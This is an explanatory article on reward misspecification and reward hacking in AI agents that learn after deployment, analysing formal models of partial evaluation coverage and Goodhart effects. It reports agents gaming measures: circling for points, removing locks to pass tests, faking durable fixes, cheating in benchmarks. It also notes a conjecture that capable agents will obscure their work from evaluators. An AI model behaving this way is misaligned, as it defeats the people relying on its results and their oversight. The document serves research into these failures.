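# Reward misspecification in deployed agents that learn from experience

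## Rewards, proxies and agents that keep learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated road or a company's computer systems, and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every situation the agent can distinguish. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) distinguishes the policy from the learning rule, the procedure that turns a history of actions and observations into a policy. A developer can release a policy with the learning rule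 switched off, or leave it on so that the agent keeps changing while people use it.

### True objective and proxy reward

The true objective is what the people who set a task want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. For most tasks no program can compute it, so developers train or select the agent on a substitute score, the proxy reward. A verifier judges an attempt and produces that score. It can be a test suite, a scoring checklist, a second model acting as judge, or a user who accepts or rejects the work.

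Reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy reward and the true objective that can change which behaviour scores best. Many differences have no such effect. For example, if a verifier gives every attempt five extra points, the same attempts still score best. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as a proxy reward $\tilde r(x,y)$ failing to preserve the preference order given by $r^*(x,y)$, the true worth of an output $y$ for a task $x$. This definition is slightly broader than the one above, since it also covers a proxy that swaps two poor attempts but still ranks the right one first.

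*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy reward can be wrong, using the example of a city that wants less congestion and lower emissions. The city may measure the right things but weight them wrongly, for instance by penalising hard acceleration too little. It may use a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. Or it may measure only part of the road network, such as the highways, in which case a controller can push congestion onto local streets.

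Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the standard example, an OpenAI agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race and used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

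### The fault, the exploit and ordinary failure

In CoastRunners, the reward was misspecified before the agent learned to circle. The fault lay in how the scoring rule worked on that particular course. Dharna and colleagues think the loop would probably not have appeared if the targets had been placed a little differently or the track had no lagoon. The hacking began later, when training found a behaviour that exploited the fault. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Specification gaming*, where they attribute such behaviour to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a poorer algorithm might miss the loophole and so end up closer to what the designer wanted. A measure can therefore be faulty for some time without anyone seeing the effects.

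Reward hacking requires no intent to deceive, and the boat had no concept of a race. Behaviour counts as reward hacking because of why training or selection favoured it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cases in which the delivered code could be identical. In both, a program contains a race condition, meaning that two operations can collide if they happen at the wrong moment, and the tests miss it. In the first case, the bug is an ordinary defect. In the second, it is reward hacking, because the agent removed the locks that prevented collisions to make the program run faster, and the test workload never triggered a collision.

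Krentsel and colleagues' definition is narrower than the one above in one respect. They count an exploit as hacking only when the stated requirements don't fully capture what people want, or the test conditions don't fully match the real world. If a requirement is written down but the tests fail to enforce it, they call this an evaluation gap, which better testing can close in principle. An agent that passes a test by returning the one answer the test expects may therefore not be hacking by their definition. It is hacking in the wider sense, because it obtains a high proxy reward without serving the true objective.

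An agent that is merely incompetent does badly on the true objective and usually on the proxy too. In long tasks, this is more common than reward hacking. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 software projects with time limits of two to ten hours and classified 526 failures attributable to the agent. Code that did not work and running out of time made up 73 percent of these failures, and reward hacking made up 15.4 percent. A language model did the classification, under a rule that counted a run as reward hacking if it showed any sign of cheating, whatever else had gone wrong. The rule therefore favours the hacking category when signs of cheating are visible, but the model would have missed an exploit that left no trace.

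Outside a controlled test, it is harder to tell why an agent misbehaved. A coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may be pursuing something other than the user's aim, or it may have misread or forgotten the instruction. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, calls the boundary between these inherently blurred. Whether an action counts as cheating also depends on what the user expects. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that looking up an existing proof may be just what one user wants but a breach of the terms in an interview. It penalises an agent for using a file that leads to the answer, but not for coming across one. By that standard, nine current agents cheated at overall rates from 11 to 78 percent in environments built to tempt them.

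### Agents in use, and what it means for them to learn

A deployed agent is an AI system in real use that acts through tools over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that plan, adapt over several steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on their surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work, with little or no human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of such products, uses three practical criteria: at least three tool calls without human help, a goal given without step-by-step instructions, and permission to change things on a computer.

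Such an agent may receive no numerical reward once deployed, but the proxy problem remains. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the user's written request as the proxy and the user's full intent as the true objective. The two differ by the requirements nobody stated, the constraints everybody assumed and the options the user had already rejected without leaving a record. An agent can therefore do exactly what the request says without doing what the user intended.

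Whether the agent also learns depends on what it carries forward from earlier work. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline and three levels. The baseline is a frozen system, which carries nothing forward, so its answers to a given question come from the same distribution no matter who asks or when. At the first level, the system learns within a session. Earlier turns of a conversation affect later ones, but the effect ends with the session. At the second level, stored memory, the system writes notes, files or reusable skills to an external store and reads them in later sessions, but its weights (the numbers in the neural network that determine how it responds) don't change. At the third level, experience changes the system's parameters, usually its weights. A product can combine several of these.

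In their notation, the system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$ after turn $t$ of session $s$, and it draws its answer to an input $x$ from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. A frozen system's state stays at its starting value $z_{0,0}$. Any other system's state changes with use, so a test at release covers only one of the states it will pass through, and two copies of the same product can develop different states because they meet different users.

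An agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that an agent built on Mistral Large passed 6.4 percent of its attempts without a memory, about 10 percent with a memory built from its own experience, and about 17 percent with one built from instruction. Changes outside the weights matter in practice. In a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues (a different Pan), summarised in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 70 percent relied on prompting ready-made models and did not tune weights.

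The continual learning that matters for consistency is lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by its experience after release, through memory or weights. This excludes learning that disappears when the session ends. It includes cases where a provider retrains a system on what users did and ships a new version, which Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude because the change is not continuous and autonomous. Behdin and colleagues, by contrast, count a code-completion product that updates this way every couple of hours as continual reinforcement learning. Either way, the system's behaviour can drift, changing gradually in a direction nobody chose.

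### One job at three sizes

Suppose a company gives an agent three jobs: fixing one failing software test, building a web page, and running the company's billing service for three months.

| | Fix one failing test | Build a web page | Run billing for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| What success means | The test passes because the fault is gone, and nothing else breaks | The content is right; the page loads fast, works on phones and for blind readers, looks good and gets visitors to what they came for | Customers pay the right amount once; refunds and taxes are correct; the books balance; card data stays safe; the service survives outages; customers stay |
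| What a verifier can check at once | That test and the rest of the suite | Links, spelling, loading time, colour contrast | Arithmetic on an invoice, replies from the payment system, whether the service is up |
| What shows up late | The same fault under an input that no test covers | Whether visitors do what the page is for; how hard the next edit is | Disputed charges, month-end accounts, tax returns, lost customers |
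| What people notice only when it is missing | A repair of the cause, not a special case for the test | Keyboard navigation, a privacy notice | Human approval for large refunds, an audit trail, a backup that actually restores |

Evaluation coverage is the share of a task's important qualities that the verifier checks. It can be complete. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that must output $(x+y) \bmod 256$ for every pair of 8-bit inputs. A computer can test all 65,536 pairs, but this checks only the sums. Speed, power use and heat tolerance would each need their own requirements. Coverage is nearly as high in the failing test example and lower in the web page example. Desai and colleagues had agents build copies of well-known web products. Ordinary tests could not easily judge look and ease of use, so on most of these tasks a second agent used the finished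 product and scored it.

The billing service is a different kind of job because much of what matters happens after the verifier runs. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests how reliably agents repair systems, gives the example of an exploit in which an agent deliberately substitutes a temporary recovery for a durable fix. The check passes, and the fault returns later. Written criteria don't make the work easy either. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had experts write scoring criteria for tasks such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. In July 2026, no model completed more than 2.6 percent of the tasks on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5 percent on at least one of the eight.

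The last row of the table is the difficult one for anyone writing a measure. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people partly discover their requirements by watching a system work. In their example, a company may not realize that it wants a person to approve refunds until the agent has paid out its first four-figure one. Besides omission, they list ambiguity, conflict between requirements, and change as sources of trouble. Change is likely over three months. Prices, tax rules and the company's own priorities can all shift, so that a proxy that followed the true objective in the first week no longer does.

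### Three meanings of "a more complex metric"

Metric complexity is the number of checks, weights and conditions a measure needs to follow the true objective closely enough. People who say that larger tasks need more complex metrics may mean any of three things.

They may mean more criteria. The billing service needs a longer checklist than the failing test does. If each criterion is independent of the others, the work of writing the measure grows in proportion to the number of criteria, and a patient team can keep adding more as long as someone thinks of them.

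More criteria may mean more interactions between them, where the value of one quality depends on another. Perfect invoices are of little use if card data leaks. If accuracy scores 1 and security scores 0, a plain average gives 0.5, which is too high for a system that leaks card data. Taking the minimum gives 0. Desai and colleagues score their web products this way, so an attempt with a broken interface gets a low score even if it passes every other test. The minimum is a crude rule, though, and finer ones take more work to write. Ten criteria form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, not counting larger groups. Most pairs may not matter, but someone has to work out which ones do.

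Or they may mean a longer delay before the result is known. The delay has little to do with the length of the checklist. "Did the customer renew after a year?" is a single criterion, but it can't be used to correct an agent today. When the result does arrive, it reflects thousands of actions and doesn't show which ones were responsible. Developers then reward something earlier that usually goes with success, which is again a proxy. Dharna and colleagues describe this problem in the dungeon game NetHack, where winning is easy to detect but so rare that it gives a learning agent no usable signal. Researchers commonly train on the game score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

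The remedies differ accordingly. A longer checklist helps with missing criteria, does less for interactions, and cannot bring a late result forward.

The concern about deployed agents that learn combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Does evaluation coverage fall as tasks grow, as it does in some formal models? If so, is the cause the number of criteria, their interactions or the delay? When a measure leaves something out, do agents exploit the omission, or do they mostly fail for ordinary reasons? Do richer measures improve the work, or do they give an agent more loopholes to find? Could real outcomes, such as bills paid and customers kept, supply what checklists omit? And can an agent that learns from those outcomes for three months still behave like the one its developers tested?

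## Formal models of evaluation that covers only part of a task

Economists studied partly measured work as a principal-agent problem long before anyone trained AI agents. A principal, such as an employer, wants a job done, and the agent who does it responds to whatever the principal pays for. In the AI versions, the developer or user is the principal and the proxy reward replaces pay. In the three models that bear on large tasks, effort moves away from whatever the evaluation leaves out, but only the latest includes an argument that the omitted part grows with the task.

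### A worker with one measured duty

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that tests measure. In the model, a worker chooses how much effort $t_i$ to give each duty, at a personal cost $C(t)$. The employer gains $B(t)$ but sees only noisy measurements, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to them. Because the worker dislikes risk, tying the bonus to noisy measurements adds a further cost. The employer chooses the bonus that maximises the joint surplus, which is $B(t)$ minus the costs of effort and risk.

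Suppose a billing clerk issues invoices ($t_1$) and sorts out customers' complaints ($t_2$). The company can count invoices exactly but cannot measure how well the clerk handles complaints. Let the clerk's cost be

$$C(t_1,t_2)=\tfrac12 t_1^2+\tfrac12 t_2^2+\tfrac12 t_1t_2-6(t_1+t_2).$$

The squared terms make each duty more tiring the more of it the clerk does. The product term makes the duties compete, since a day full of invoices makes every complaint harder to face. The last term is there because people do some work willingly, which Holmstrom and Milgrom consider important once there are several duties. With a bonus of $\alpha$ per unit of invoicing and nothing for complaints, the clerk adds effort to each duty until the next unit costs as much as it pays:

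$$t_1+\tfrac12 t_2-6=\alpha,\qquad t_2+\tfrac12 t_1-6=0.$$

The solution is $t_1=4+\tfrac43\alpha$ and $t_2=4-\tfrac23\alpha$. On a fixed wage ($\alpha=0$), the clerk gives each duty 4 units. Each unit of bonus adds 4/3 units to invoicing and takes 2/3 of a unit from complaints. The table shows the surplus when a unit of invoicing is worth 3 to the company.

| Bonus | Effort on invoices | Effort on complaints | Surplus if complaint work is worth 3 a unit | Surplus if it is worth 6 a unit |
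|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 48 | 54 |

If the two duties are equally valuable, the best bonus is half of what an invoice is worth, and paying the full value is no better than paying no bonus. If complaints matter twice as much as invoices, the best bonus is zero, because any bonus would make the clerk more tired, and the company's gain from extra invoices would exactly equal its loss on complaints.

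Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for one measured and one unmeasured duty is

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of one more unit of each duty, the $C_{ij}$ are second derivatives of the cost, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. In the clerk's case the formula reduces to $B_1-B_2/2$. Noise lowers the bonus further. With $r\sigma^2=4$, the best bonus for equally valuable duties falls from 1.5 to 0.375. If doing one duty makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be higher than it would be for the measured duty alone.

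They also prove a more extreme result for a home repair contractor. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless if the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured part, and that, pay aside, the contractor has no preference about how to divide the hours between the two parts. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to spend every hour on finishing on time. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

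This conclusion depends on the contractor doing some useful work without a bonus. A language model that has learned from human writing may similarly do some useful work on the parts of a job that nobody scores. The CoastRunners boat learned from the game score alone, so it had no such tendency, and weakening its reward would not have led it to race.

Actual contracts fit the theory fairly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned branches of the same chains typically get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to look after things that sales figures don't measure. If the measurable and unmeasurable parts of a job can be separated, an employer in the model does better by giving them to different workers and paying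 a strong bonus only for the measurable part.

### A proxy that leaves out something people value

The employer in this model knows about both duties and considers both when setting the bonus. A developer, by contrast, may be unable to list everything that matters, and the agent may go on optimising the incomplete list for a long time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses that case. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent optimises a proxy that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes and increases with each of them. It changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as high as resources allow.

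They illustrate this with a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path, with starting values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
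|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past balance | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy and the true value rise together up to the point of balance, so until then a developer would have good reason to be pleased. After that, the proxy rises by another 0.14 points while the true value falls by 1.86 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher. The harm depends on how low the minimum is and how people weigh the losses against the gains.

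Their main theorem covers both. Its condition is that, for every level of value $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than $u$. The condition holds if and only if, for every proxy of this kind, every omitted attribute and every $u$, however low, optimising the proxy brings true value down to $u$ or below whenever the floor on that attribute is low enough.

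An example with two attributes illustrates the compactness condition. Let $s_1+s_2$ be at most zero, let the proxy be $s_1$, and let true value be $-2^{-s_1}-2^{-s_2}$. The value is −2 at $(0,0)$, about −32 at $(5,-5)$, and about −1,024 at $(10,-10)$, so the damage is limited only by the floor on $s_2$. If people valued the sum $s_1+s_2$ instead, the same trade would do no harm however far the agent took it. The compactness condition excludes this second case. It typically holds when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. The content feed illustrates the reversal but not unlimited loss, because its constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

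The theorem applies regardless of the task's size, whether the proxy omits one attribute out of four or ninety out of a hundred. It does not determine how far an agent can optimise a fixed proxy before value falls.

The remedies require further assumptions, including diminishing returns throughout. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitably written proxy rises only when true value does, but the agent must then protect attributes nobody has listed. The principal can instead revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the principal's only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, one that sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as doing so raises the proxy. The principal includes the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, lets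 the agent work briefly, and chooses again. In the content feed, the principal should start with revenue and engagement and stop at the point of balance, where no attribute matters more than another. The principal can reach the best feasible state by combining the two remedies, using a proxy that pairs the most and least pressing attributes at each step.

Revising the proxy works only if the principal can see all the attributes while the agent is working, and if the agent acts slowly relative to how often the principal reviews its work. In the earlier billing service example, lost customers and tax errors may take months to appear, so a principal who revised the proxy every week would do so without knowing about them.

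### A model in which coverage falls as tools are added

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI agents and add a claim about growth. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of the work has $N\ge2$ dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers only $K$ of them, with $K<N$.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
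4. The agent has a limited amount of effort.
5. An agent with $T$ tools has at least $T+\varphi\,T(T-1)/2$ quality dimensions, one for each tool and one for each pair that interacts. The constant $\varphi$, above 0 and at most 1, is the share of pairs that do.

Quality $i$ has a true weight $w_i$ and, if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight $r_i$. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the score, as opposed to the true objective, determines what the agent does. The agent behaves as if a covered quality had the weight $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$ and an uncovered one only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. The distortion index is this effective weight divided by the true one:

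$$D_i=\begin{cases}\lambda\, r_i/w_i+(1-\lambda) & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ 1-\lambda & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent has nine hours to divide among three equally valuable qualities, and each quality grows with the square root of the time spent on it. The best plan gives each three hours. If the evaluation covers only two of them, at their true weights, and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the effective weights are 1, 1 and ½. Time is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the agent spends four hours on each covered quality and one hour on the uncovered one, a third of what the best plan gives it. The total value falls by about 4 percent. Wang and Huang prove that, in general, an uncovered quality never gets more effort than in the best plan, and that it gets strictly less whenever both plans give every quality some effort.

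Wang and Huang propose that developers compute the index before release by measuring how strongly a reward model responds to each quality. The index is useful for ranking qualities of similar importance, but its absolute value can mislead. They state that a covered quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. In the example, however, cutting both reward weights to 0.9 lowers those indices to 0.95, yet the agent still spends nearly four hours on each quality instead of three. A quality's index matters only relative to the others. Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026) implements the idea in software, with an index that measures how poorly a set of probes covers each quality. Its reported experiments, on two reward models, test other parts of the software.

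The claim about growth follows from the fifth axiom. If every pair of tools interacts, an agent with 5 tools has 15 qualities to evaluate, 5 for single tools and 10 for pairs. With 50 tools there are 1,275, of which 1,225 are for pairs. Three checks per tool cover all the qualities in the first case and about 12 percent in the second. Wang and Huang argue that adding a tool takes a roughly fixed amount of engineering, while testing it against all the existing ones takes more work each time. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage tends to zero as tools are added.

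They then conclude that hacking becomes more severe without bound. This doesn't follow from what they prove, because the earlier result they rely on shows that incomplete coverage causes some distortion, but not that lower coverage causes more. The table extends the square-root example, with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and equal true weights, and gives the share of achievable value lost under two assumptions about the score.

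| Tools | Qualities | Checks | Coverage | Value lost if each check keeps its weight | Value lost if the whole score keeps its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 210 | 60 | 29% | 6% | 22% |
| 50 | 1,275 | 150 | 12% | 4% | 41% |
| 500 | 125,250 | 1,500 | 1% | 0.6% | 78% |

If each check keeps its weight as coverage falls, the loss first rises and then shrinks towards zero. At 500 tools, the agent neglects almost everything equally, so it divides its effort nearly as it would under the true objective. If the score as a whole keeps its weight, each remaining check gains weight as coverage falls, and the loss keeps growing. The second assumption is probably closer to ordinary training, where a single overall score drives learning however little it covers. But the axioms don't include this assumption, and the conclusion about severity depends on it.

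### How many interactions matter

Wang and Huang defend the fifth axiom by pointing out that tools which never interacted would not be worth combining. This shows that the share of pairs that interact is above zero, but the proof requires that share to stay constant as tools are added. If one pair in ten matters, three checks per tool still cover 87 percent of the qualities at 50 tools, though coverage falls to 12 percent at 500. If each tool instead interacts with just four others, $T$ tools have $T$ single qualities and $2T$ pairs, so three checks per tool cover everything, however many tools there are.

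Records of tool use look somewhat more like the second case. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2025) analyses 6,014 tool calls by an agent in a simulated science laboratory. Predicting the next call without knowing the earlier ones was about as hard as guessing among 11 equally likely options. Knowing the previous two calls reduced this to about four. Moving to a new place was followed by one particular action 88.7 percent of the time.

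*ToolNet* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that about 80 percent of the tools in a large public dataset were each followed by fewer than six different tools. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the tools were called fewer than six times and so could not have been followed by six different ones.

In coding products, a few tools account for most tool use. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports this for Claude Code and OpenClaw, two agents with dozens of tools each. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of nearly two million tool calls from real users' sessions, tools users had installed through the MCP standard made up only 1.4 percent of calls.

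How often an agent uses a tool is a poor guide to how much the tool matters. The command for leaving planning mode accounted for 0.1 percent of the calls in *SWE-chat* but 14.7 percent of the last calls before the agent replied to the user. A billing agent might issue a large refund only once a month, but that call would be the most important to check. Counting tools can also hide interactions, because a command line counts as one tool but lets an agent start almost any program.

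### Checks that cover many qualities at once

The growth argument can also overstate how many checks are needed, because it assumes a separate one for each interaction. Software testers have long known that separate checks are often unnecessary. The US standards agency NIST reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that it has seen none that required more than six. One test run covers many pairs of settings, so for a fixed number of values per setting, the number of runs needed to cover every pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. Going from 5 settings to 50 multiplies the pairs by more than 120 but the runs by only about 2.4. The comparison with agents is imperfect because settings are not tools and because each run needs a known right answer, and a tester can recognize a crash more easily than a refund to the wrong customer.

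For the same reason, one end-to-end check can cover many tools. A test of the billing service could simulate a month of customer activity and compare the money collected with the money owed. This would reveal an error between any two tools if the error changed a balance, but it would miss a leak of card data, which changes no balance.

Wang and Huang reject this solution. They count a single overall score as one covered dimension, whatever goes into it, and so would put the coverage of a 50-tool agent at one in 1,275. But a score equal to $\sum_i w_iq_i$, the sum of all the qualities at their true weights, is also a single number, and in their model it would lead the agent to divide its effort perfectly. Such a score is hard to obtain because it must respond to every quality in the right proportion. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly note that the usual solution in employment, letting the worker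 keep the profits, fails when nobody can observe the profits well enough.

An evaluator who can run only a limited number of checks can also draw them at random and keep them secret. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a developer who trains an AI system knowing how it will be scored. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks gives the developer no incentive to improve anything outside it. If the evaluator instead scores one task drawn at random from a private set, the developer's best response is to do well on everything that might be in the set. This can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, if the developer believes they might be in the set.

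The benefit shrinks as the evaluator publishes the tasks it has used. In a version of their model where the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, Truong and colleagues bound the evaluator's loss by a quantity proportional to $m/(m+n)$ once $m$ of the $n$ tasks are published. With 1,275 tasks and ten published per round, this fraction is 7 percent after ten rounds and 44 percent after a hundred. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, found a similar trade-off for human workers with two tasks. Keeping workers unsure which task will pay more reduces gaming but exposes them to more risk.

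### Requirements an agent can infer

Human workers routinely do things that aren't in their contracts. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), they count their community's disapproval against an action even when the contract doesn't cover it, and AI systems will need some way to do the same. A capable language model was trained on a great deal of text about billing and can probably infer that customers don't want to pay twice.

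In Wang and Huang's model, an agent that acts on such knowledge has a lower $\lambda$. In the nine-hour example, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the time spent on the uncovered quality from 1 hour to 2.6 hours. At $\lambda = 0$ the distortion disappears, even though the evaluation covers no more of the task than before. Better inference could therefore offset falling coverage as agents improve.

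It may not do so automatically, because an agent can know what people want and still do what its training rewarded, so $\lambda$ depends on training as well as on knowledge. Wang and Huang also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that beyond some level of capability an agent will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. Asking people also takes effort. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) shows that the number of messages a person and an AI may need to reach agreement rises with the number of objectives and possible situations, even if both are fully rational.

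### Conclusions that hold when interactions are sparse

The proof that coverage tends to zero is the main formal reason to expect agents with more tools to be harder to evaluate, but it fails if each tool interacts with only a few others. The other results don't need dense interactions. One unmeasured duty that competes with a measured one is enough to make the clerk neglect complaints. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem needs only one omitted attribute with a low enough minimum value, and Wang and Huang's basic result needs only one uncovered quality.

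The loss from omitting a single quality differs between the models. Suppose there are 50 tools with four partners each, giving 150 qualities, and the evaluation covers 149 of them. In the square-root example with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and each check at its true weight, the agent loses less than 0.1 percent of the achievable value, because value is a sum and the missing quality is a small part of it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the loss can be as large as the floor allows, because one attribute at a very low level can outweigh everything else. A billing service has qualities of both kinds, since a slightly clumsy invoice layout does little harm but a backup that doesn't restore could end the business.

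Sparse interactions also don't address delayed effects. The clerk chooses effort once, and Wang and Huang's agent works for a single period with an evaluation at the end. Neither model includes a customer who leaves in the third month because of a mistake in the first. Delayed effects like this could still reduce coverage on longer jobs, and coding tests of increasing size offer a way to measure how large the gaps in coverage become.

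## Formal results on optimising an imperfect measure

In the content feed example, true value rose with the proxy until the point of balance and then fell. How the proxy's errors behave under optimisation pressure determines when such a fall begins and whether a developer can stop in time. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection favours high scores. A developer applies little pressure by keeping the better half of an agent's attempts and a lot by keeping only the best in a million.

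### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2019), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The billing service can illustrate each one.

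- **Regressional:** a high score reflects luck as well as quality, so the month with the fewest complaints was probably not quite as good as it looked.
- **Extremal:** a relation that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Few complaints usually mean good service, but none at all may mean that the complaint form is broken.
- **Causal:** the proxy goes together with the goal but doesn't bring it about. Satisfied customers may open their invoices promptly, but nagging everyone to open them sooner satisfies nobody.
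- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims learns how the measure works and exploits it, like a contractor who earns a bonus for few complaints and makes complaining difficult.

### Why almost every useful proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, asked what a proxy would need in order to be safe under any amount of pressure. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under a reward function $R$. A proxy $\tilde R$ is hackable with respect to the true reward $R^*$ if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

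$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi')>J_{\tilde R}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi')<J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

A proxy fails this test if some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers true value. A proxy that gives every policy the same score passes, but it is trivial because it can't guide anyone.

Suppose the billing agent can ignore a complaint, apologise, or fix the fault. These responses are truly worth 0, 1 and 3, and customers rate them 0, 2 and 3, so the ratings rank them correctly. But an agent that fixes half the faults and ignores the rest averages 1.5 on both scales, while an agent that only apologises averages 2 in ratings and 1 in true value. The ratings are therefore hackable. This does not matter if the agent has time to fix every fault, since doing so scores best on both scales. If it has time only to fix half the faults or to apologise for all of them, the ratings favour apologising,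 even though fixing half has the higher true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies are normally hackable. If the agent may follow any policy, including random mixtures of actions, the only unhackable proxies are the trivial ones and those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's average reward is a sum over situations and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that situation. Two genuinely different sets of rewards therefore always disagree about some small change in behaviour. If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. The ratings would be such a proxy if the agent had to treat all complaints alike.

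Under this definition, a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training process would move from one to the other. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for all policies. It doesn't determine how often optimising a proxy does harm, or how much.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

The simplest way to apply pressure is to let an agent make $N$ attempts and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out the result when true quality $G$ and proxy score $P$ both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. They put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Then

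$$G=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is the part of quality that the proxy misses. Since $Z$ is independent of $P$, choosing the highest $P$ reveals nothing about it, and its average in the chosen attempt is zero. The expected quality of the chosen attempt is therefore

$$\mathbb E[G_{\text{chosen}}]=\rho\;\mathbb E\big[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big].$$

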